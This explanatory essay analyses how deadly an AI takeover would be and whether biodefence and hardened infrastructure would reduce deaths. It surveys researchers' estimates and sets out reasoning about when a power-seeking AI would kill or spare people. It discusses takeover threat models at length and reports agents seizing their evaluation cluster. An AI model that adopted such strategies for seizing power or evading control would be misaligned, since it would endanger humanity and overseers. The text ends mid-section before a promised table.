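# Would biosecurity and hardened infrastructure make an AI takeover less deadly?

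## What an AI takeover is and what the defences are

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, against the intentions of the people who built them. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Most writing in that field is about how likely a takeover is and how to stop one. A much smaller literature covers how many people would die if prevention failed, and whether preparations made beforehand, such as cleaner indoor air or power grids that resist sabotage, would reduce the number of deaths.

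### Takeover, death and extinction

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most careful definitions in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation. An AI is misaligned if it ends up going egregiously against its developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls it. Greenblatt excludes cases where the AIs acquire their power by paying or trading with people and largely keep their side of the deal. He also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

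These clauses exclude cases where a general uses obedient AI to stage a coup or a terrorist releases a pathogen with a chatbot's help. Biodefence would also save lives in a terrorist attack like this, so the overall argument for it is stronger than the argument from takeover alone.

Greenblatt defines death to include any change made to people without their informed consent that they would consider about as bad as dying, or that turns them into someone extremely different. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, everyone would count as dead. Copying a person's mind into a computer also counts as killing them, unless they consent or would be fine with it on reflection. Air filters and backup generators don't protect against these harms. Greenblatt thinks such harms are unlikely, so they add little to his estimates of deaths, but the estimates do include them.

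In the same notes, extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines omnicide less strictly, as the killing of all or almost all humans. If a takeover killed everyone except a few thousand people in a shelter, it would be omnicide but not extinction. Those survivors would barely change the death toll, but they could largely determine whether humanity has a future.

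Disempowerment means surviving but no longer having any real say over what happens to the world. The lethality of a takeover is the expected share of people alive at the time who die because of it, given that it happens. Lethality does not include every harm. Greenblatt notes that survivors could meet fates as bad as death or worse, and that the long-run future would probably be much less good even if nobody died.

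### Three quantities that the question mixes

"Would these defences make a takeover less deadly?" sounds like a question about lethality only. In practice people who argue about it slide between the chance that a takeover happens, the deaths if one succeeds, and the deaths from attempts that fail. It helps to write the expected share of people who die as a sum over three cases:

D = (P<sub>T</sub> × L) + (P<sub>F</sub> × F) + (P<sub>0</sub> × 0)

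- P<sub>T</sub> is the probability that a takeover succeeds, and L is its lethality.
- P<sub>F</sub> is the probability that AIs attempt a takeover and never succeed, and F is the expected share of people who die in those attempts.
- P<sub>0</sub> is the probability that no AI ever makes an attempt, in which case nobody dies from this cause.

The three probabilities add up to one. If an early attempt fails and a later one succeeds, the whole sequence counts as the first case, and L includes deaths from the early attempt. This follows Greenblatt, who includes earlier failed attempts among the causes of death in a takeover.

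This example uses Greenblatt's guess of about 50 percent for L. The other inputs are invented: a 20 percent chance of a successful takeover, and a 10 percent chance of failed attempts that kill 2 percent of people on average. Expected deaths come to 10.2 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people. A defence that cut L from 50 to 45 percent would reduce expected deaths by one percentage point, or about 80 million people. Deterring a tenth of the successful takeovers would save as many people, and turning that tenth into failed attempts would save nearly as many. Halving the deaths from failed attempts would save only a tenth of a point, though it would save more if P<sub>F</sub> were larger, and a full point if failed attempts killed a fifth of humanity.

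The sum also helps explain why two people can agree about the technology and disagree about its worth. Someone who thinks that a successful takeover would kill everyone regardless will value the defences only if they make a successful takeover less likely. Someone who thinks that the AIs would have no reason to kill will see little value in them. The defences can make a takeover less deadly in the cases between these two, where the AIs might or might not kill people, depending partly on how hard people are to kill.

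The terms also cannot move independently. If a society blocks the violent routes to power, the AI may turn to persuasion instead. Such a switch to another method when one is blocked is called substitution. P<sub>T</sub> may hardly change, but L would fall, because the remaining route kills fewer people. A defence that blocked only the bloodless routes could raise L by pushing the AI towards violent ones.

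Failed takeover attempts get little attention in this literature and may deserve more. Greenblatt points out that if there are many different rogue AIs in the world, it is more likely that at least one would gain from mass death, for instance through a pandemic. He adds that some measures could reduce these deaths even if they don't prevent a takeover in the long run. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), which summarises lectures by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, says that the recent hack of the AI company Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. In that incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano also lists escalations that did not happen; for example, the agents did not treat humans as obstacles. The incident is therefore some evidence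 that takeover attempts can occur, but almost no evidence about how many people they would kill.

### The reference scenario

Discussions of a deadly AI takeover often return to *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with two endings that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company keeps using an AI that its own safety researchers distrust, and that AI builds a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) to serve its own goals. The superintelligence uses good advice and ordinary lobbying to gain effective control of the company, the government and finally a vast robot economy. In mid-2030 it kills most people with an engineered pandemic because they are in the way of its factories, then uses drones to hunt down the few survivors.

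In the story, people probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, and the pandemic comes more than two years later. The killing clears land and plays no part in winning power. A perfect defence against the pandemic would therefore not prevent this takeover, though it might reduce the number of deaths if the AI didn't use its drones on everyone instead.

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and presents its story as a best guess at one possible future. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a discussion thread he started, Kokotajlo wrote that he expects real events to be much less clean than the story's ending, perhaps closer to a messy war,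 and that pressure to keep the story short had made the ending neater. He still thinks humanity's position would be grim by then, but filters, stockpiles and working water pumps would be more useful in a messy war than in a sudden and total strike.

### Takeovers that leave people alive

In the same scenario, the AI has taken over by the end of 2029 but has not yet carried out a massacre. It has disempowered people through politics, by thoroughly capturing political institutions. Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people live on a luxurious basic income. Leaders go through the motions of leading, and everyone knows that the machines would win any fight.

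In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower kind of takeover. They argue that people could lose their influence without any sudden jump in AI capability and without any AIs coordinating to seek power. Economies and states, they reason, serve human interests partly because they need people. In the United States, labour income is about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI does the work instead, most of that income no longer goes to workers, and they have less influence as consumers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and the companies that profit can use their growing wealth to shape politics and culture so that the process continues.

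Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes of gradual disempowerment. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an ostensibly wealthy economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains that humans depend on. This could end in extinction. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a form of takeover that could kill people but need not. Defences against attack would make little difference to it, because a water system hardened against sabotage can still fail when its owner no longer has a reason to run it.

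This gradual scenario also fits the definition awkwardly, because nobody seizes anything and because Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each AI with its designers' wishes would not be enough to prevent it. It counts as an AI takeover only if the AIs end up with effectively all power against their developers' intentions, however they get it. Some also dispute the mechanism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and takes this account as one of its two main targets.

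### Two families of defence

Biodefence means measures that prevent, detect, block or treat pandemics, natural or engineered. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts on AI and biology had converged on layered defences: safeguards and access controls on AI models, screening of synthetic DNA orders and other points in the supply chain, monitoring and incident response, and preparedness that reduces the damage when prevention fails. The first layer looks weak against a takeover, because training a model to refuse users' dangerous requests does not stop an AI that is trying to cause a pandemic for its own ends. Screening could still hinder an AI that has to buy its materials from humans. Preparedness affects lethality most directly, because it works whoever the attacker is. It includes the filtered air, early detection and stronger immunity that Vitalik Buterin (2025),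 in *My response to AI 2027*, proposes as defences against AI 2027's race ending.

Hardening means making changes in advance so that an attack on people or on vital systems does less damage. The critical systems are power, water, food and computing. A city can survive for a while without most of its economy, but it cannot go long without water, which in most cities needs electric pumps. For computing, Buterin has in mind software that its developers have checked mathematically for flaws, isolation of the small core of code that has to be trustworthy, and chips whose users can verify what they contain. Protecting food partly means working out what people could eat if the usual supply failed, which David Denkenberger discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), an interview on catastrophes that could cause global starvation. Biodefence and the hardening of critical systems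 overlap. If biodefence relies on networked sensors to warn of a new pathogen, an attacker can defeat it by switching off the sensors.

Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable where feasible, but doubts that it always is. He argues that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't dress everyone in body armour. He thinks the best strategy against superintelligence is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned.

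### Who has put numbers on it

Few people have examined the question in detail. Greenblatt asked how many people a takeover would kill. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that the race ending underrates defence, and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to him. Larsen has tried to estimate how much of the total risk would disappear if biological attack became impossible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a "four pillars" plan that his team thinks could cut the risk of extinction from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers the related question of whether defensive AI could hold off an AI capable of takeover, but reaches no firm answer.

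These estimates are all judgements, because nobody has observed a takeover and no experiment comes close to one. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and Buterin warns against acting as if his own arguments were near-certain. Multiplying or averaging the estimates would also be hard to justify, because they are about different things. Greenblatt's 50 percent assumes that a takeover has happened, Snyder-Beattie's "half" refers to biological catastrophes, which need not involve a takeover, and Larsen's estimate is about total risk.

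Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, people should act in roughly the same way whether a takeover would kill 25 percent of humanity or 90 percent. That seems right for someone deciding whether to work on preventing takeovers, which is worth doing in either case. But someone with a budget for air filters or backup pumps seems to need a different answer, because they have to know whether spending the money could reduce the deaths at all.

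## The ways people would die, and which of them a defence can prevent

How much air filters and backup water pumps would help in an AI takeover depends on what is killing people. Greenblatt distinguishes three causes in his notes for Redwood Research. AIs might kill people because it helps them win or keep power (expedient killing). They might make the Earth uninhabitable by building factories and power plants very fast (industrial expansion). Or they might actively want people dead. His guess that about half of all people would die, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction, combines all three. The defences are useful almost only against expedient killing.

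### Expedient killing

An AI that hasn't yet secured its position might kill large numbers of people because they could resist it, shut it down or build a rival. Greenblatt also counts killings after a partial takeover, when the AI holds most of the power but people are still a small threat to it.

He thinks most of humanity could die from expedient killing, or almost nobody. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would find it harder to make victory nearly certain by other means. But an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a while. For takeovers in which industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he guesses that about 25 percent of people die from expedient killing in expectation, with a 5 percent chance that everyone does.

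Filters and vaccines would reduce deaths in a pandemic, and a robust grid would reduce deaths in the weeks after an attack by keeping water pumps and hospitals running. The defences could also deter an AI from expedient killing, which is a means to an end, because it would have less reason to attack if doing so would kill fewer people and leave the survivors alert. But Greenblatt doesn't divide his 25 percent by method. It could consist mostly of pandemic deaths, or mostly of deaths from weapons that neither filters nor generators would stop.

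### Industrial expansion

In this case the AI already has effectively all the power, and people die as a side effect of what it builds. Greenblatt imagines AI-run industry growing until it boils the oceans, or takes apart the biosphere or the whole planet for energy and materials. Neither vaccines nor a hardened grid would protect people from this, because they would still need air, water and a tolerable climate.

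Greenblatt thinks everyone would die, probably in this way, if an AI with full power had no reason to keep people alive. His estimate is much lower than 100 percent because the AI would give up so little by sparing people. Sparing them would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the AI plans to use resources far beyond the solar system, he estimates that it would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss.

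He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough to save them. That implies roughly a 70 percent chance that the AI has such a motive and it is enough. The AI may also have a much stronger motive, with perhaps a 30 percent chance that it would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive. This lowers the chance that the motive isn't enough from 20 percent to about 15. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all.

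He ends up with a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, which includes a 15 percent chance of extinction. In expectation about 30 percent of people die:

- 15 points come from extinction.
- About 7 points come from other cases in which a high fraction of people die.
- About 7 points come from cases in which a smaller fraction die.

Hardening might save some people in scenarios short of extinction. If pollution or a changed climate ruined harvests but left parts of the planet habitable, people with stored food and their own water supply would survive longer. This would help only if the damage stopped, or the AI moved people to safety, before the supplies ran out. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very slight motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and house them in a shelter. Anything people had built beforehand would then have little effect on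 their survival.

### An active wish to kill

AIs learn a great deal about humans in training, so a misaligned AI could develop goals about humans in particular, which it might satisfy by killing or drastically altering them. Greenblatt also says an AI might harm people to carry out a threat, either its own or one that another system rewards it for carrying out. He thinks such motives are unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the fate of the humans now alive. He guesses that these motives add an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

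Defences would do little against an AI that intended to kill people, because they wouldn't change that intention. If a pandemic failed, the AI could try something else, and after a takeover it would have as long as it liked to keep trying. Defences could still matter if the AI attacked before it had secured full power, since a failed attack might warn people in time to stop it.

### The most that defences could save

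Greenblatt doesn't calculate how many deaths the defences could prevent. The arithmetic below uses his figures to find a rough ceiling, assuming that defences prevent all expedient killing and change nothing else about the takeover.

In 15 percent of takeovers, expansion kills everyone, so preventing an earlier massacre saves nobody in the end. In the other 85 percent, an average of 25 percent of people die from expedient killing. The defences could therefore save at most 0.85 × 25 percent, or about 21 percent of humanity.

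This assumes that everyone the defences save goes on to survive, but some would die anyway, from expansion or because an AI wanted them dead. If the causes of death are independent, 75 percent of the people who would survive everything else would also survive expedient killing. Greenblatt estimates that 50 percent would survive overall, so without expedient killing about 67 percent (50 ÷ 0.75) would survive. Expected deaths would fall from 50 percent to about 33 percent, or by about 17 points. In a world of 8 billion people, a reduction of 17 to 21 points would save 1.4 to 1.7 billion lives if a takeover happened.

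The causes are probably not independent. Greenblatt points out that a strong motive to keep people alive could greatly reduce deaths from every cause. An AI willing to carry out a massacre is therefore more likely than average to let its factories kill the survivors, which would push the saving below 17 points. Real defences would also be imperfect. If they stopped half of the expedient killing, they would save 8 to 11 points at best, and less if the AI switched to another method. However, the ceiling leaves out any takeovers that the defences might deter altogether, which would be part of the total risk that Larsen tried to estimate.

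### Would AIs care enough to spare people?

The ceiling depends heavily on the 15 percent chance that expansion kills everyone, which in turn depends on whether AIs would have even a slight motive to spare people. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think AIs almost certainly would not have such a motive, at least not one that would keep people alive and well.

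In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them for several independent reasons. It could use the energy in living things. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. And people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all for signs of this. One commenter replied that several AI guards per person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

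A common reply to Soares's view is that the solar system is so big that an AI could easily leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI wouldn't do this just because it easily could. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and he compares asking a superintelligence to let that light through to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77.

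Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But that doesn't mean trading with someone is always more profitable than taking their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay.

Both sides agree that keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for all of humanity, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The two sides disagree about whether an AI would want to use even this much.

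Paul Christiano, commenting under Soares's post, argued that an AI would plausibly care at least a little about human survival. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and pointed out that people would spend far more on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected AIs' preferences to be similarly messy. He could see putting the chance that an AI would care a little as low as 50 percent, but not 10 percent.

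Soares replied that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he thought such an AI would build an optimised imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing us. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this argument. An AI that wanted to preserve people might still edit them to suit its other preferences, just as people who want to preserve nature might remove its most painful parasites if they could. Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Greenblatt would also count forced changes of this kind as death, so he and Soares disagree here about probabilities, not definitions.

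Whether an AI would spare people also depends on how it weighs a small loss against a very large total. It would spare them if it were willing to give up a small share of its resources for them. But a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, so an AI that compared outcomes in absolute terms might like people a little and still prefer the galaxy.

Greenblatt gives further reasons why a slight motive to spare people might not be enough. An impatient AI could see even a month's delay as a serious loss. An AI might never act on such a minor priority, as human organisations often don't. Several AIs might also be racing each other and unable to coordinate. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' delay hardly matters to AIs as a group, but an AI that waited that long during a war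 could lose a large share of what it might have won.

Part of Greenblatt's 85 percent relies on trade rather than on the AI being kind. Aliens might offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. Beings it can never meet might do the same through what philosophers call acausal trade, in which each side keeps its part of a bargain because it predicts that the other will too. Nobody can test whether such trading partners exist or would care about us.

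*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reviews the exchange between Soares, Yudkowsky and Christiano and finds it unresolved. That still seems right, since none of them has evidence about the preferences of AIs far smarter than people. Being nearly certain that an AI would not care about people at all seems unjustified when even a little caring could be enough for it to spare them. But a probability of 85 percent also seems high for a motive that depends partly on aliens.

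### How the ceiling shrinks for pessimists

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, mostly because of possible trade with aliens. If everyone dies whenever the AI doesn't care, expansion would cause extinction in at least 85 to 90 percent of takeovers. Defences against expedient killing could make a lasting difference only in the rest. The table repeats the calculation for different chances of extinction from expansion. It keeps Greenblatt's 25 percent for expedient killing and assumes that everyone the defences save goes on to survive.

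| Chance that expansion kills everyone | Most that the defences could save | Lives, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Greenblatt) | 21 points | 1.7 billion |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 1 billion |
| 90% | 2.5 points | 200 million |
| 99% | 0.25 points | 20 million |

Yudkowsky and Soares's view belongs near the bottom of this table. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though it gives no number and explains that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. On their view, the defences would hardly change how many people die in the end, though they might delay many deaths by months or years, which people might value.

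### A higher death toll for a different reason

John-Clark Levin expects more deaths than Greenblatt does, for reasons that have different implications for the defences. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, he argues that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He doubts that people would let factories kill them by accident. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately, and they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills about half the passengers, and he thinks a similarly narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

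Levin also thinks AIs may be less rational than Greenblatt assumes. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A superintelligence that did the same might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. If this is right, Greenblatt gives too little weight to the possibility that an AI would actively want to kill people, and the defences would help less.

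His view of resistance is more favourable to the defences, because extermination to crush resistance is a form of expedient killing. He points out that societies often absorb damage up to a point and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of capacity, and then the death rate can rise more than tenfold. He also lists electric grids and manufacturing supply chains as systems that protect people in this way. If he is right, small improvements in hardening would usually save nobody, while an improvement that kept society from collapsing could save almost everyone. The most people the defences could save would then be higher than Greenblatt's figures imply, but the defences would be less likely to come close to saving that many.

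Levin gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He says this means a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ (29 + 8) is about 89 percent.

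On this reading, none of the 63 percent counts as a takeover. But an AI could take over and kill almost nobody, as the one in *AI 2027* did before it released its pandemic. If 20 of Levin's 63 points were takeovers of this kind, expected deaths would fall to 33 ÷ 57, or about 58 percent. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore arise because they count different events as takeovers.

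Other estimates are also hard to compare. In his comment under Soares's post, Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, but two billion deaths would be about a quarter of humanity, not half. In September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote, without giving a probability, that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

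Under the same post by Soares, Greenblatt first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people. He later changed this to perhaps 20 percent, with a 40 percent chance that more than half would die. Because the ceiling rests on such unstable guesses, it is precise enough to distinguish a billion lives from twenty million, but not 17 percentage points from 21.

### Is it worth paying to survive without power?

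Greenblatt, Christiano, Soares and Levin disagree about the death toll, but none of them thinks it should greatly affect how much people worry about takeover. Part of the reason is that if humanity kept control, its descendants might eventually fill many galaxies with good lives, and a disempowered humanity would probably lose nearly all of that. Soares says this is why he hasn't thought much about the details of survival. Christiano says he cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, and that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. If Anyone Builds It describes humanity's confinement to a "terrarium" as a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

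Another commenter under Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares answered that many people say this, but that he expects they would change their minds on reflection. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), which ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides a little evidence that people see survival without power as very different from death. About 80 percent of respondents did not consider disempowerment to be doom. Only 21 people answered that question, and they chose to take part, so the result is a poor guide to what the general public thinks.

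Giving great weight to people who are alive now is a common moral view, and most doctors and firefighters act on it every day. On this view, a chance to save a billion lives is an enormous benefit, even if the survivors never regain control of the world. The case for saving them is stronger if they would live in comfort, as people do in *AI 2027* before the pandemic, than if they would spend their lives in a shelter on a ruined planet.

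But preventing a takeover would save these people too. On Greenblatt's figures, preventing a takeover saves half of humanity in expectation, while perfect defences, which would end all expedient killing, save about 17 percent per takeover. Perfect defences would therefore save about as many people now alive as preventing a third of takeovers. If expansion kills everyone 90 percent of the time, they would save only about as many as preventing one takeover in 40. Someone who also values the long-run future should favour prevention more strongly, because prevention protects that future and keeping people alive after they lose power mostly doesn't. The defences would be the better use of money only if they were much cheaper than preventing takeovers, did a lot of good in other disasters, or also made takeovers less likely.

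## When an AI seeking power would kill people and when it would spare them

Filters and vaccines can't stop every attack, so defences could prevent most expedient killing only if they also gave an AI a reason not to attack. The argument that they could do this has four premises:

1. The AI wants power, and it kills people only if that helps it win or keep power.
2. It compares the plans open to it and picks the one with the best prospects.
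3. Defences lower the chance that a plan based on mass killing would work.
4. The AI has another plan that needs no mass killing, and the defences make that plan the better one.

If all four are true, the AI may still take over, but it kills far fewer people. Buterin and Snyder-Beattie both use parts of this argument. The argument depends heavily on how much better killing would serve the AI than its other plans, because defences can remove a small advantage more easily.

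### Would an AI choose its plans coolly?

The argument doesn't apply to an AI that wants people dead as an end in itself. Greenblatt thinks such an AI is unlikely, so on his figures the first premise would hold in most takeovers. The second premise is less certain because a superintelligence might act irrationally, as Levin fears.

Human institutions haven't always been rational about weapons. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union invested heavily in smallpox as a weapon, although a disease that contagious could spread back to the country that released it. The Soviet Union may have spent up to 1 percent of its defence budget on biological weapons. He said that weapons programmes develop bureaucratic interests that diverge from what would be strategically useful. This example is about building weapons rather than releasing them, and an AI able to take over the world would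 probably plan better than a Soviet ministry. But it is a reason to doubt that an attacker always abandons a weapon that is no longer useful.

### What an AI could gain by killing

Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people because killing would do more to improve their chances of taking power. If a superintelligence had a 99.9 percent chance of taking power without killing anyone, killing people could raise that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points. A weaker AI that started with a 40 percent chance could raise it by up to 60 points.

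Christiano argued similarly in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought that killing most people might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict. He found this especially plausible for a weak AI, which might have no other way to be sure that people weren't a threat. For a very powerful AI, he called the advantage of killing people a rounding error. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity.

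But an AI can also be too weak to kill many people. Another commenter under the same post thought the first AI that tried to wipe out humanity might well be unable to. The most dangerous AIs may therefore be in the middle, able to kill billions of people but unable to win reliably without doing so.

An attack wouldn't have to kill everyone to be useful to such an AI. The essay *Extinction Attacks* argues that its purpose would be to leave humanity too weak to recover before the AI overtook it. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity might be enough. People might be slightly more powerful than the AI the day after the attack but still lose because its power grew faster than they could rebuild. This is a problem for the third premise, because a defence could save billions of lives and still leave the AI's plan intact. To deter an attack, defences have to protect people's ability to respond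 as well as their lives.

An AI might also gamble. Snyder-Beattie, who credits Greenblatt with the idea, described an AI that uses biological weapons to devastate humanity and then rebuilds from what is left, attacking again if the first attack leaves survivors. This would appeal most to an AI that was running out of time, for example because its developers were about to replace it with a model that had different goals.

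### Why an AI might need people alive

The most practical reason to spare people is that AI systems depend on their work. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues this in reply to Yudkowsky's claim that losing to a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. If everyone died at once in a society like today's, AI Impacts argues, the AI would probably not survive either. Its computers need electricity from power plants that people run and repair. Its specialised chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. A few companies in different parts of the world control each step, and much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of their engineers.

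*Extinction Attacks* gives a rough timetable for an AI that killed everyone but left the hardware undamaged. It would have to take over jobs in power generation and grid maintenance within hours or days. It could replace other parts of the economy over weeks, months or years, but it would have only a few years before much of its computing equipment wore out.

AI Impacts also considers how an AI might get around this problem. It might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but it couldn't be confident of success without practising. Even robots with hands as good as a person's would have to learn the skills. Practice would be hard to hide, because an AI making chips or running its own power grid is much easier to notice than an AI lying about its goals. An AI could instead persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need large numbers of people in many countries to cooperate.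 An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* likewise argues that an AI that can't replace all human workers remains vulnerable, and that people would see an army of ordinary robots being built and attack it before it was finished. It makes an exception for a world already full of robots.

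That exception may be the most likely case. In *AI 2027*, governments and companies build a robot economy openly, so nobody has to be tricked into ignoring a secret one. People who wanted cheaper chips would probably be glad to have an AI practise making them. One reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious ways to reduce the difficulties. One such way would be to kill most people but keep enough skilled workers alive. An AI's dependence on human labour is therefore a good reason to expect it not to kill everyone early on, but a weaker reason to expect it to spare most people, and neither reason applies once robots can do the work.

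Some hardening could reduce an AI's dependence on people sooner, and with it the AI's reason to spare them. *Extinction Attacks* suggests keeping the AI supply chain reliant on human labour, and keeping data centres connected to national grids instead of giving them their own power supply, so that an AI would be less sure of surviving an attack on people. A grid that could run for months without its engineers would save lives in a disaster, but it would also keep the AI's computers on if the engineers were dead.

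### Allies, retaliation and reluctance

An AI might also want human allies, as Greenblatt suggests. They could be particularly useful if several misaligned AIs were competing. In the discussion thread that Kokotajlo started about Buterin's essay, the commenter GideonF imagined an AI that could either split the universe with two rival AIs or defeat them with humanity's help. If people let it keep 80 percent of the universe, it would do better than with the third it would get by sharing with its rivals. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful. Ruthenis may well be right, but an AI that needed people for several years would still have a reason not to kill them during those years.

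The AI would also have to consider that an attack might fail. According to *Extinction Attacks*, a pathogen meant to kill billions of people might kill only hundreds of millions because the AI couldn't test it enough. More testing would make the attack more reliable but also easier to detect. Snyder-Beattie similarly argued that countries can test a nuclear weapon and know what they will get, but that it is very hard to know how a biological weapon will behave once released. If an attack killed 100 million people and the survivors knew which AI was responsible, they would probably shut it down and try to delete every copy.

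People could shut down an AI after a failed takeover even if it had killed no one. Killing makes retaliation more likely because mass deaths would unite people against the AI, but only if they find out it was responsible. An AI that could make its attack look like a natural pandemic or a terrorist plot would face less risk of retaliation.

The AI might also be reluctant to kill. Greenblatt thinks that a very slight wish to keep people alive might save them from industrial expansion but probably wouldn't do much to reduce expedient killing. Avoiding killing during a takeover could require a far larger sacrifice than slowing down factories, perhaps lowering the AI's chance of winning anything at all by several percentage points. An AI willing to give up a thousandth of its winnings to avoid killing people would spare them only if killing raised its chance of success by less than about a tenth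 of a percentage point. A strong reluctance could substantially reduce the killing, but on Greenblatt's figures an AI probably wouldn't care that much.

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* is more optimistic. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because groups of powerful agents often settle into such arrangements. This is plausible as long as people are strong enough to do the AI serious harm in a fight. The argument is less reassuring once people can no longer hurt the AI, although it would then also gain less by killing them.

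### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI has a lethal plan with a 0.90 chance of success and a sparing plan, which kills almost nobody, with a 0.80 chance. Winning is worth 1 to the AI and losing is worth 0. The AI is somewhat reluctant to kill, so it subtracts 0.05 from the value of the lethal plan. That leaves 0.85 for the lethal plan and 0.80 for the sparing plan, so the AI chooses the lethal plan.

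Now suppose biodefence cuts the lethal plan's chance of success by eight percentage points, to 0.82. The lethal plan is then worth 0.77, less than the sparing plan, so the AI chooses the sparing plan. Billions of people might survive as a result, even if nobody ever uses the filters against an attack.

The table adds four variations. In each of them, biodefence has already cut the original lethal plan to 0.82.

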